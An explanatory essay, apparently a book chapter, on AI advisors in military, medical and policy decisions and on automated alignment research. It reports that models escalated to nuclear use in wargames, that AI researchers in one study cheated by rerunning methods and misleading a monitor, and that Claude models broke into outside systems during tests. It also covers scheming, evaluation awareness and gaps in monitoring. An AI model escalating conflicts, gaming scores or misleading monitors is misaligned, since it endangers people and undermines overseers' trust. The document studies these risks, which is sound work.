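Researchers can check whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, but not whether a blockade would have started a war, so they test strategic judgement in games.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Schneider and colleagues (2024) had five language models run rival nations in a simulation. According to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), over 14 simulated days the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The worst model was a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained on human feedback.

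In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with details of the scenario. The models also did not properly account for differences between opponents.

The most detailed games so far come from Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 crises. Each turn worked as follows:

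1. Each model assessed the situation and its own abilities.
2. It predicted the opponent's next move.
3. It announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement.
4. Both actions took effect at once. Occasionally the game replaced one with a more violent action to simulate an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew.

In 95% of the games, both sides made nuclear signals, such as raising alert levels. Claude crossed the threshold for using nuclear weapons on the battlefield in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and the accident rule twice turned a less extreme choice by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

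The models could also choose among eight concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, but none ever did, even when losing badly. Threats didn't often make opponents back down either. After an action at the nuclear level, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 crossed the battlefield threshold in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Payne acknowledges that only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed. Still, a government that had tested GPT-5.2 only in crises without deadlines would have thought it far more cautious than it was.

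These models were commanding nations rather than advising them. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the advisor's role by asking eight models to recommend an action in 151 expert-written scenarios. Each model answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended threats, and no model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 1.9% of its answers.

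When models were given the same escalation prompt five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. A leader who asks once may therefore get advice that a second answer would contradict. Seven of the eight models were also most likely to recommend nuclear options when advising North Korea. This could be a bias or a reasonable view of North Korea's position, and the benchmark has no correct answers that would show which it is.

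The language a model reasons in can also affect its advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), a model advises a fictional country in a dispute over a resource. The model chooses only the tenth action, after nine rounds of escalation that are the same every time, so any difference in its choice must come from the language. According to a summary by Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

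### What a game can show about a real crisis

None of these results gives the probability that an AI advisor would lead a real government into war. In Payne's games, models played against other models, every game ended with a winner, and nobody had to answer to voters or allies or deal with real deaths. The games had no human players for comparison. All these studies also used models older than the best ones now in use, so the exact rates are out of date.

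Nobody is sure why the models escalate. They may have learned it from books about war, or the rules of a game may reward it. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a game between two nuclear powers with a border dispute and called for research into the cause. If the rules are to blame, a better game would remove the problem, but if the tendency comes from training, the model could also escalate when advising real officials.

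A more realistic player would not solve everything either. Cohen (2026), in *Don’t Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, argues that even a model that could imitate human decisions in a game would not capture how strange people are. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, adds that in open-ended games a language model often decides both what a player attempts and what results. If the model is wrong about how wars develop, it could then produce both a bad plan and a simulation in which that plan succeeds.

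Matlin concludes that such games are useful for exposing faults in AI advisors but cannot show that an advisor is safe. This seems right. An advisor whose recommendation changes with the language of the question is faulty, however unrealistic the game. But an advisor that gives calm advice in a hundred games may still fail in a crisis unlike any of them. A defence ministry could reasonably reject an advisor because of its record in games, but a good record should not be its reason for following one.

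### Losing the skill to do without the advisor

People can also become unable to reject advice because they no longer know how to do the work themselves. The best-known measurement of this comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. Researchers at four Polish centres compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the centres introduced AI that marks suspicious growths on the screen. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

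If the AI caused the drop, the doctors missed an adenoma in about six more patients per hundred when they worked without it. But the study was observational. The patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods, and doctors may have used the AI for different kinds of patients once they had it. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* advises caution about the result for reasons like these, but accepts that AI may change how doctors behave.

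There is also some evidence in the other direction. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors. The two findings could both be true, since beginners may learn from the marks where to look, while experts may stop looking for themselves because they have the marks.

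Loss of skill would be harder to notice among policy staff or intelligence analysts, whose work produces nothing as easy to count as adenomas. An organisation could watch for it by having staff do a sample of the work without AI each month and scoring the results. This would also keep it possible to switch the advisor off.

### Remedies, including some that failed

Many organisations hope to solve the problem by having people form their own judgement before they see the AI's. The evidence that this works is weaker than its popularity suggests. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which some doctors used AI for a first opinion and others for a second. Both groups made better diagnoses than doctors using conventional resources, but pairing the AI with a doctor did not automatically improve on the AI alone. In the skin-disease and aircraft experiments,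 everyone committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and many still gave up a correct one.

A written first judgement also preserves any disagreement with the advisor, so a colleague can ask what new evidence changed the official's mind. It may also help catch omissions. An ecologist who lists every way the fungus could harm bees before reading the advisor's report will notice if the report leaves one out, but might never think of it after reading the report first.

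Showing an AI's sources can lead people to accept a wrong answer. In 48 decisions in Chanda and colleagues' study, doctors were right at first and then saw a wrong answer from the AI. When they judged that none of its sources supported the answer, they kept their own in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source did, they kept their own in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the sources at random, so the doctors may have read them more generously when the answer already seemed convincing. The sources were still a useful signal on average, since the AI was right 92.9% of the time when most of the doctors who rated a question saw support in the sources, and 65.8% of the time when they did not.

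Explanations have done no better. *AI Consilium* mentions an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI made doctors less accurate, and visual explanations of its output did not correct this. A source or an explanation is most useful if the reader checks it. The ministry's reviewer should open the study the advisor cites and see whether it included wild bees.

Telling people how reliable the advisor is may help those who know how to use the information. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the system or analyst was described as extensively tested, and 4.6% when it was described as still in training. For the comparable members of the public, the description made almost no difference. But past reliability can also make people less vigilant. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found more automation bias with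 consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. As advisors improve, their remaining errors may become harder to catch.

General training in AI did not make the doctors in Pakistan immune to automation bias, though there was no untrained group to show how much it helped. More specific instruction has a better record. In flight simulator experiments described in *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, participants who were taught about automation bias and told to verify the system's output did better than those who were not. Making people responsible for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions also reduced the bias.

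Two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone, perhaps because both members were looking at the same screen. Simply requiring two signatures on a decision is therefore a doubtful safeguard.

Assigning someone to object might work better, since that person has a reason to look for faults, but the case for it rests more on argument than on experiments with wrong AI advice. An objector who doesn't believe the objections may also raise weak points that colleagues can easily dismiss. The ministry could give the job to someone who has real doubts and knows about bees, and let that person delay the release until somebody answers the objection.

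### Acting in stages

If people may fail to reject bad advice before they act, they can at least arrange the action so that they get another chance. In a staged action, they carry out a small part of a plan, observe the result and only then decide whether to continue. To release its fungus in stages, the ministry should:

1. **Limit the first stage** to a loss the country could survive. The island should be farther from the mainland than the spores can travel.
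2. **Wait long enough for the harm to appear.** If damage might take two summers, a trial of one summer would be falsely reassuring.
3. **Set the stopping rule in advance.** For example, the release ends if bee numbers fall 10% further than on a similar island without the fungus.
4. **Name the person who can stop it**, and don't make that person's career depend on the project's success.
5. **Keep a way back**, such as healthy bee colonies in a place the fungus can't reach.

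The ministry needs a stopping rule because a plan becomes harder to stop with every stage, as the operation against the Chinese ship did. It is much easier to point to a number everyone accepted a year earlier than to argue for a halt from scratch.

Staging doesn't work for every decision, because some harms take decades to appear and some actions have no small version. In a conflict, whether a step can be reversed also depends on how the other side responds. A government may regard a brief, limited blockade as a test it can call off, but its opponent may respond with an attack. A government that wants to test advice about a conflict would do better to start with steps that threaten nobody, such as a private offer to negotiate.

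### What a check is worth

Checks cost time and money, so an organisation needs some idea of when they are worthwhile. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the advice is wrong, and acting on wrong advice would cost 1,000, in whatever unit the organisation uses. The expected loss without a check is

0.02 × 1,000 = 20

A check that catches 70% of errors lets 30% through, which leaves an expected loss of

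0.02 × 0.30 × 1,000 = 6

The check is therefore worth up to 14. In general,

value of a check = chance of error × share of errors caught × loss avoided

This assumes that the check happens before anyone acts, that people heed it, and that it never stops a good plan.

| Situation | Calculation | Worth up to |
|---|---|---|
| The original check | 0.02 × 0.70 × 1,000 | 14 |
| Reviewers defer to the advisor and catch only 25% of errors | 0.02 × 0.25 × 1,000 | 5 |
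| The chance of error is really 5% | 0.05 × 0.70 × 1,000 | 35 |
| A second check catches 70% of the errors that remain | 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.70 × 1,000 | 4.2 |
| A second check shares most of the first one's blind spots and catches 20% of the errors that remain | 0.02 × 0.30 × 0.20 × 1,000 | 1.2 |

In the second row, automation bias removes almost two thirds of the check's value, although the organisation may be paying the reviewers just as much. Keeping reviewers independent can therefore be a better investment than hiring more of them.

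False alarms reduce the value too. If the check wrongly stops one good plan in ten, and each unnecessary stop costs 50, the expected cost is

0.98 × 0.10 × 50 = 4.9

so the check is worth only 9.1. The ministry can treat delay in the same way. If the pest destroys crops worth 1 every week, a check without false alarms pays for itself as long as it takes less than 14 weeks and costs nothing else.

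The island trial is a check that does some damage of its own. Suppose the island holds 1% of the country's wild bees, so a bad fungus would cost 10 there, and the trial reveals the danger 70% of the time. The expected loss is then

0.02 × (10 + 0.30 × 990) = 6.14

instead of 20, so the trial is worth up to 13.86 even though it puts some bees at risk.

These sums treat a 2% chance of losing 1,000 as equal to a certain loss of 20. That is reasonable for an organisation that faces many such risks and can absorb an occasional loss. A country that could never replace its wild bees should be willing to pay more than 14 for the check.

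## Judging AI research that says a stronger AI is safe

An agriculture ministry can try its fungus on one small island before releasing it everywhere. An AI company can also start small with a more capable model, by using it only inside the company or giving it few permissions. But a model with a hidden objective could behave well throughout the trial and pursue that objective only after a wide release. So the company needs other reasons to believe the model is safe, and it increasingly relies on AI systems to provide them.

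These AI researchers write code and run experiments, so they do more than advise. Their conclusion about the new model is still advice, because people read it and decide whether to deploy the model.

### The plan

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, outline a plan that several researchers have proposed in different versions:

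1. People build AI agents that can do safety research and confirm that these agents are not scheming.
2. The agents and human researchers study how to make the next, somewhat more capable generation safe.
3. Someone combines the results into an overall safety assessment of that generation.
4. If the assessment is good enough, the company deploys the new agents, which help to study the generation after them.
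5. People hand over more of the work each time, and the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at all of it.

An overall safety assessment is a judgement, based on all the evidence, of how likely an AI system is to be safe to deploy. Bowkis and colleagues treat it as an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. It may be a formal argument, a report or one person's opinion. To justify deployment, it must be calibrated and show a low risk. For example, an assessment that correctly reports a 30% chance of scheming is good research but a reason not to deploy.

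Small risks add up over the generations. If each assessment leaves a 2% chance that the next agent is scheming, and these chances are independent, the chance that at least one of ten generations is scheming is

1 − 0.98^10 ≈ 0.18

A single scheming generation of AI may be enough to compromise later ones, because it could sabotage the research on them. People must also be able to judge a research agent's work well enough to assess the generation after it.

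Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, builds its assessment from numbered claims. One is that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. The report bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, an examination of how the company trained the current models, and tests of those models. It also lists its limitations and includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI.

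AI already does much of the underlying work. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the result. People still make the major decisions, including whether to deploy. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, thought it unlikely that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate this work, though it found the model much stronger than its predecessor on tasks with checkable results.

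### Safety inferred from indirect measures

The plan could fail because the first agents are scheming and sabotage the research, or because nobody finds a way to make the next generation safe. In the second case, people at least know they have failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both aside and examine a third possibility, in which honest research looks convincing but contains errors that nobody notices. The company then deploys a dangerous model, believing it is safe. John Wentworth, who doubted that checking work is always easier than producing it, thinks disaster is more likely to come from this kind of failure than from scheming.

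Nobody can safely test a very capable AI by putting it where it could do serious harm and waiting to see whether it does. Researchers must instead use indirect measures, such as honesty tests, signals inside the model, and experiments on weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody then has to judge how much these results reveal about the very capable one.

Judging such research is a hard-to-supervise task, meaning that it has no clear criteria of success and human judges make systematic errors on it. A lack of clear criteria alone does not make a task hard to supervise. For example, few people could define exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but almost everyone can tell whether it does. Experts disagree, however, about what an honesty test implies for a future model, and even if they agreed, they might all be wrong.

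Indirect measures can fail badly. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from some that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. Models may also detect that they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, writes that in 43% of audit transcripts of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal signals linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made. For three earlier models the figure was 32–36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of whether this awareness makes the model behave better or worse. Without that information, a reader can't tell how much to adjust the test results.

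Work that looks routine also requires judgement. An AI that searches another model for bad behaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to provoke them and which results to report. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model did well on hard software tasks, but on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. A reviewer who saw only a report of the chosen measures would have had little reason to ask about the others.

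### What review lets through

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, reports that in controlled trials human reviewers found between a quarter and a third of the errors or weaknesses deliberately inserted into a manuscript, and that training them helped little.

Review also changes which errors remain. Developers use people's verdicts to help train AIs that do research, so those AIs learn to avoid the mistakes people notice. Suppose an AI's studies contain 50 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 50 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. If training on the reviewers' verdicts removes errors in the same proportions, 5 obvious errors and 45 subtle ones will remain.

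| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Reviewers find | Reviewers miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After training | 5 | 45 | 9 | 41 |

Suppose training halves the number of errors in an AI's research, from 100 to 50. The number that reviewers find falls from 50 to 9, but the number they miss falls only from 50 to 41. A manager who counts only the errors found will overestimate the improvement. Found errors fall faster than missed ones whenever the people who train a system share blind spots with the people who check it.

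Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why AI errors may be harder to spot than human ones. AI systems make mistakes no person would make. For example, an AI might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and let the model being tested see the name. Reviewers could easily correct such a slip, but they wouldn't think to look for it. Later, AI systems may use arguments or concepts that no human can follow, so reviewers couldn't find the mistakes in them. AI systems may also begin to design the measures of safety themselves, and a flaw in one measure would then affect every study aimed at improving the score.

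The volume of AI work makes these problems worse. Pistillo and colleagues calculate that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week on its most-used internal platform, and that people read about 50 of them. People therefore read at most about one in a million of all transcripts on that platform. This monitoring is for harmful behaviour rather than scientific quality, but the same shortage of human attention affects checks of both.

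Better records can help reviewers find errors. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoveryAgent*, planted errors in an AI-written biology paper and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four had the paper and its code, and found an average of 0.25 planted errors. The other four also had a full record of the research and an AI that could search it, and found an average of 3.5. With so few people the exact numbers mean little, but the gap is large. The audit AI also helped discover that the research system had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid. Because the record showed when this had happened, the researchers could go back to an earlier point and rerun the work.

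AI reviewers also have blind spots. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. Litvak had created the other seven by deleting information, not by inserting a mistake. Safety assessments are especially vulnerable to omissions. If a reviewer names something that an assessment has left out, others can check whether it matters, but nobody can check the answer "nothing is missing" in the same way.

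Anthropic has had a problem of this kind. In July 2026 it disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts and that the search had missed some, though nobody has suggested that the agents hid anything. Staff noticed the gap in August because they were collecting transcripts for METR, an outside organisation, and they then found a fourth incident. The company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

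### When there may be no second try

Science survives many mistakes because later work corrects them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. Nobody died because of this error while it lasted. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the aether in 1887, and Einstein's special relativity gave physicists good reason to abandon the idea in 1905.

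Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this process, because a mistaken assessment can lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. Their argument holds only for failures that nobody can undo. Anthropic, for example, learned from its incidents. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing increased uncertainty after the disclosures.

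Trial and error therefore works for now, while failures are survivable. It becomes less useful as models improve, because a fix that worked on a weaker model may not work on a stronger one, and a capable model that was scheming would have reason to avoid small failures that people could learn from. The safety assessments that most need to be right the first time will be of models unlike any that people have safely tested.

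### Ten studies and one assumption

An assessment can also be wrong even when every study in it is sound, if somebody combines them badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming. All ten might assume the "persona selection model", a theory that training brings out one of the many characters a model has learned to imitate, and that this character explains the model's behaviour. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

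Suppose that before any research the chance that the agent is scheming is 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that each study's favourable result is twice as likely if the agent is not scheming as if it is. If the studies are independent, each one halves the odds, and after ten the odds are

1 to 4 × 2^10 = 1 to 4,096

or about 0.02%. Now suppose that the shared assumption has a 10% chance of being false, in which case the studies count for nothing and the risk is still 20%. The risk is then

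0.9 × 0.0002 + 0.1 × 0.20 ≈ 0.02

or 2%, about 80 times as high. Almost all of it comes from the second term, as it did when an advisor's argument for a tiny risk might have been flawed.

| Evidence | Chance that the agent is scheming |
|---|---|
| No studies | 20% |
| Ten independent studies | 0.02% |
| Ten studies that share the assumption | 2% |
| A hundred studies that share it | 2% |
| The ten, plus one study that does not need it | 1% |
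| The ten, after further work cuts the chance that the assumption is false to 1% | 0.2% |

Ninety more studies of the same kind would barely reduce the risk, which a single study of a different kind halves. Testing the assumption that the studies share is better still. A company that can produce a hundred studies in a week should therefore spend much of that effort finding and testing what they have in common.

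The 10% must be the reviewers' estimate after seeing the results. Every model may pass tests that rest on a false assumption, so ten passes are slight evidence that the tests don't work. If a safe agent always passes, and a scheming one passes each test half the time when the assumption is true, an initial estimate of 10% that the assumption is false should rise to about 12%, and the risk to about 2.5%.

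Real studies may share training data, methods, human reviewers or the AI that wrote them, and some of these connections will be unknown. The formula for how many independent opinions a panel is worth needs an average correlation between pairs, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that studies in a group can depend on one another even when no two are correlated. The connections can also change suddenly. If the next agent learns to influence its own training to preserve its goals, all the studies that assumed it couldn't will fail together. Banks made a similar mistake before the 2008 financial crisis. They used years of rising house prices to estimate how many borrowers would default together, but prices then fell across the country.

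Giving AI research less weight would help with occasional bad studies, but it doesn't solve the problem of a shared assumption. Some of the paper's readers think people will do this because they will know the research is unreliable, so the main harm will be wasted effort. Suppose reviewers distrust each study so much that they count its result as only 1.2 times as likely if the AI is safe as if it is scheming. If they treat a hundred such studies as independent, they will still calculate a risk of about three in a billion, when the true figure is 2%.

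The company could instead ask an AI to choose a few key studies, and people could properly examine how those studies connect. The assessment would then depend on whether the AI had chosen well, which people would also find hard to check.

### Two ways to train better judgement

Since human approval is a poor guide on hard-to-supervise tasks, developers need another way to train AI researchers to do them well. One option is to train on a task that is easier to supervise and hope the skill carries over. For example, an AI researcher may need to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest. Developers can't reliably score such designs, but they can score predictions of how models will do on existing honesty tests.

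An AI can predict test results perfectly even if the tests can't distinguish an honest model from one that recognises tests and changes its behaviour to pass them. Training an AI to predict those results may therefore not teach it to judge safety research, even though the two tasks look similar and the AI may learn a lot about why models behave as they do. To find out whether the skill carried over, developers would have to score the AI's judgments of safety research, which they couldn't do in the first place. A good theory of how skills transfer would remove the need for this scoring, but nobody has one yet.

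Optimists point out that models already write well, though good writing has no precise definition. Bowkis and colleagues reply that human feedback works for writing because people can recognise good writing when they see it, but works much less well for judging whether an experiment shows that a future model is safe.

Developers could also use scalable oversight, a family of methods that help people supervise work too difficult for them to judge directly. Most of these methods, including debate, break a hard question into easier ones. Breaking up a safety assessment produces some questions with clear answers, such as whether the code ran correctly, and others that experts may still disagree about, such as how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately deceptive model is to a large one. The method helps only if those disputed questions are easier to judge than the original.

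A team must then combine the answers. This is simple if each answer is a step in a logical argument, but in a safety assessment each is a probability, and the probabilities are correlated. Bowkis and colleagues think no existing method combines them satisfactorily. The team could therefore answer every small question correctly and still get the large one wrong, as in the example of the ten studies.

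They propose experiments that could show how serious these problems are:

- Give an AI the notes and code of a real research project that finished after its training data ends, and compare how well it and human researchers continue the project.
- Have AI systems forecast groups of related events, to measure whether they allow for correlation.
- Ask people without expertise to solve already solved research problems with AI help, and compare different ways of organising the teams and the review.
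- Have one AI hide errors in a collection of papers while a team of people and AI systems tries to find them.
- Have an AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and score it by how well another AI can predict the original conclusions from those studies alone.

Most of these experiments need questions with known answers, so they use problems that experts can judge and others can't, or problems that researchers have recently solved. The experiments would take few resources compared with the harm a mistaken deployment could cause. But their evidence is also indirect, because an oversight method that helps a novice match an expert may not help the expert judge work that no human understands.

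### Research that can be checked like ordinary science

Carlsmith, the philosopher who set out the six-premise argument about power-seeking, is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He aims for an AI that can do alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. It needn't be superintelligent, so people don't have to judge work far beyond their own level. He argues that if people could have solved the whole alignment problem without AI, they can certainly build such an AI, which would then do the remaining work much faster.

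Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In "number go up" research, people try to improve a score, such as how rarely a model flatters its user. Ordinary empirical science has no single score, but researchers can make predictions, run further experiments and see which interpretation fits the results. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue. Humans have a good record of judging ordinary science and a much weaker one with conceptual questions.

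According to Carlsmith, much alignment research resembles ordinary science. If someone claims to have found the part of a model that represents deception, for example, others can alter that part and see what happens. Carlsmith therefore thinks people can safely automate much of this research, then use it to improve the methods for judging the rest. Thousands of experiments on oversight, or on how models generalise from one task to another, might make conceptual work easier to check.

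Carlsmith also expects commercial pressure to help. Companies want AI that can do biology, design products and improve AI itself, and all of this work can be hard to evaluate. Any solutions might carry over to safety research. But Carlsmith warns that they may come too late, and that mistakes in commercial work may matter less than mistakes in safety research. For example, a company that trusts a bad business plan eventually sees its revenue fall, and can usually try another plan.

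Carlsmith agrees with Bowkis and colleagues that a safety case is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues think the worst errors occur in this step. They and Carlsmith disagree mainly about how much of this work there is and whether people can do most of it themselves. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building a human-level AI researcher requires no great conceptual advance. Even if he is right, assessing its successors will need more of this conceptual judgement.

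### AI researchers against 28 people

The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from an experiment that Anthropic announced in August 2026. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI researchers built on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten known faults in small language models, including sycophancy, deception and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault the experiment worked as follows:

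1. AI agents surveyed the existing research.
2. Five AI researchers worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and submitted its code to an AI monitor.
3. The researcher then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. It rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.
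5. The researchers saw one another's methods and scores, and tried again.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved. For example, raising a result from 40% to 70% achieves half of the possible 60 points. Chen and colleagues combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes a root. A method that achieved 90%, 60% and 0% would have an ordinary average of 50% but a geometric mean of zero, so an AI researcher couldn't score well by improving one benchmark and neglecting another.

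The methods worked beyond the benchmarks the researchers had been trying to improve. For each of the ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark. Selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the faults in almost all the longer, simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years of experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the faults. On all seven, the best AI method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from the human ideas, but these did no better than 30 runs in which the AI chose its own direction.

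The contest was uneven, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, while the AI researchers could learn from each attempt. The AI score was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck raised it. If 150 methods were equally good and random error typically moved each score by two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. The hidden benchmarks and conversations show that the gains were not just luck, but they don't show how the people would have done with 150 attempts. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can search quickly for good methods, but weaker evidence that it has better ideas than people.

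In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which is close to what the plan requires. After about 60 hours, Opus scored 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But Sonnet had been trying to improve the score on that audit, so the result is weaker evidence about faults the audit doesn't cover.

### Why fixed benchmarks mattered

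All this was possible because people had already decided what to measure. The AI researchers only had to find out whether a set of scores had gone up, which a separate program checked, and never had to determine whether a model was safe. Chen and colleagues chose the task partly for this reason, and cite Bowkis and colleagues on the danger of tasks whose results can't be checked this way. The choice of measures also mattered, because when the AI researchers tried to improve a single benchmark, the gains didn't carry over to others.

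In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) counts designing such measures as conceptual research, and expects AI to automate the experiments before it can automate choosing what to measure. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) adds that some questions are hard to turn into a score, including whether a safety method will still work on smarter models. An overall safety assessment has to answer that question.

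The experiment also left these matters untested:

- **Unknown faults.** Without a benchmark, the AI researchers have no score to improve. A new or very rare fault may be the one that matters most in a more capable model.
- **Slow faults.** Some may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so 30 minutes of training and a quick test wouldn't reveal them.
- **Lasting effects.** Nobody checked whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.
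- **Overall risk.** Correcting ten faults doesn't give the probability that a model is scheming, and nobody had to combine the results into one.

Some of the AI researchers cheated even with fixed rules. Monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the AI resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it imitated a benchmark in its training data or tried to mislead the monitor about its plan. Only one cheat, a lucky rerun of a good method, reached the top three for its fault. Chen and colleagues caution that these systems weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

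More open-ended research has gone less well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), AI agents tried to produce two complete research papers. Expert reviewers rejected both, and the agents made poor use of feedback from AI reviewers. The AI reviewers also rejected the papers, but the study had no good paper for comparison, so nobody can tell whether they recognised bad work or would have rejected any paper.

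### Questions for an outside reviewer

Someone outside the company who has to accept or reject an overall safety assessment can't repeat all the research behind it. But they can ask the following questions, and assume a higher risk if any go unanswered.

1. **What exactly is the probability about?** It should cover the uses and permissions the company plans, including any research the new model will do on its successors.
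2. **Have the tests ever caught a model that was known to be dangerous?** The company should run them on models that it has secretly trained to misbehave. If those models pass, a pass by the new model is worth little.
3. **Did the model know it was in a test?** The reviewer needs to know how often this happened and how the model's behaviour changed as a result.
4. **What do the studies have in common?** For each shared assumption, the company should estimate the chance that it is false and the risk that would remain if it were.
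5. **What did the company leave out?** Ask for the full record of experiments, including failures and abandoned measures, and for the reasons behind each choice of measure.
6. **How many planted errors do the reviewers catch?** Pistillo and colleagues recommend planting flaws throughout the AI's work and counting those that get past both the monitors and the people. American airports do something similar by projecting fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images. Some of the planted errors should be omissions, and the real catch rate is probably lower, because people are more alert when they suspect a test.
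7. **Did the same AI do the research and review it?** A review by Claude of an assessment of Claude may find useful mistakes, but it can't count as independent.
8. **Can the people who approve the deployment say no?** Pistillo and colleagues describe a trial in which people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favour 86% of the time. The company should present its decision-makers with some deliberately flawed proposals and report how many they reject.
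9. **What could earlier outside reviewers see and publish?** When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August assessment for METR, they worked only from the company's own report, and Anthropic could veto publication. It removed nothing, and their conclusions did not change. But a review on those terms can test the reasoning in a report far better than it can find evidence that the report leaves out.
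10. **What result would have stopped the deployment?** The company should have written this down before the research began. If no result could have stopped it, the assessment played no part in the decision.

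## Dividing effort between limiting AI power and preventing AI error

An AI company has to guard against models that pursue aims of their own and against models that are honestly wrong. Its safety staff must divide their time between the two dangers, and governments and charities that fund safety research face the same choice. Limits on an AI's power would have done little about the false report on the Chinese ship, but that doesn't settle how to divide the effort, because one danger may be much larger than the other or much easier to reduce.

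### Wentworth's case and Shlegeris's reply

In 2025 John Wentworth criticised AI control, a research programme that tries to keep AI systems from causing catastrophes even if they intend to. Its supporters hope the first AI systems able to speed up research dramatically will work out how to make much stronger ones safe. Wentworth accepted that such an early system might scheme successfully, and he thought the 2–20% probability that many researchers give for this was sensible. But he thought most of the danger came from the stronger systems that would follow.

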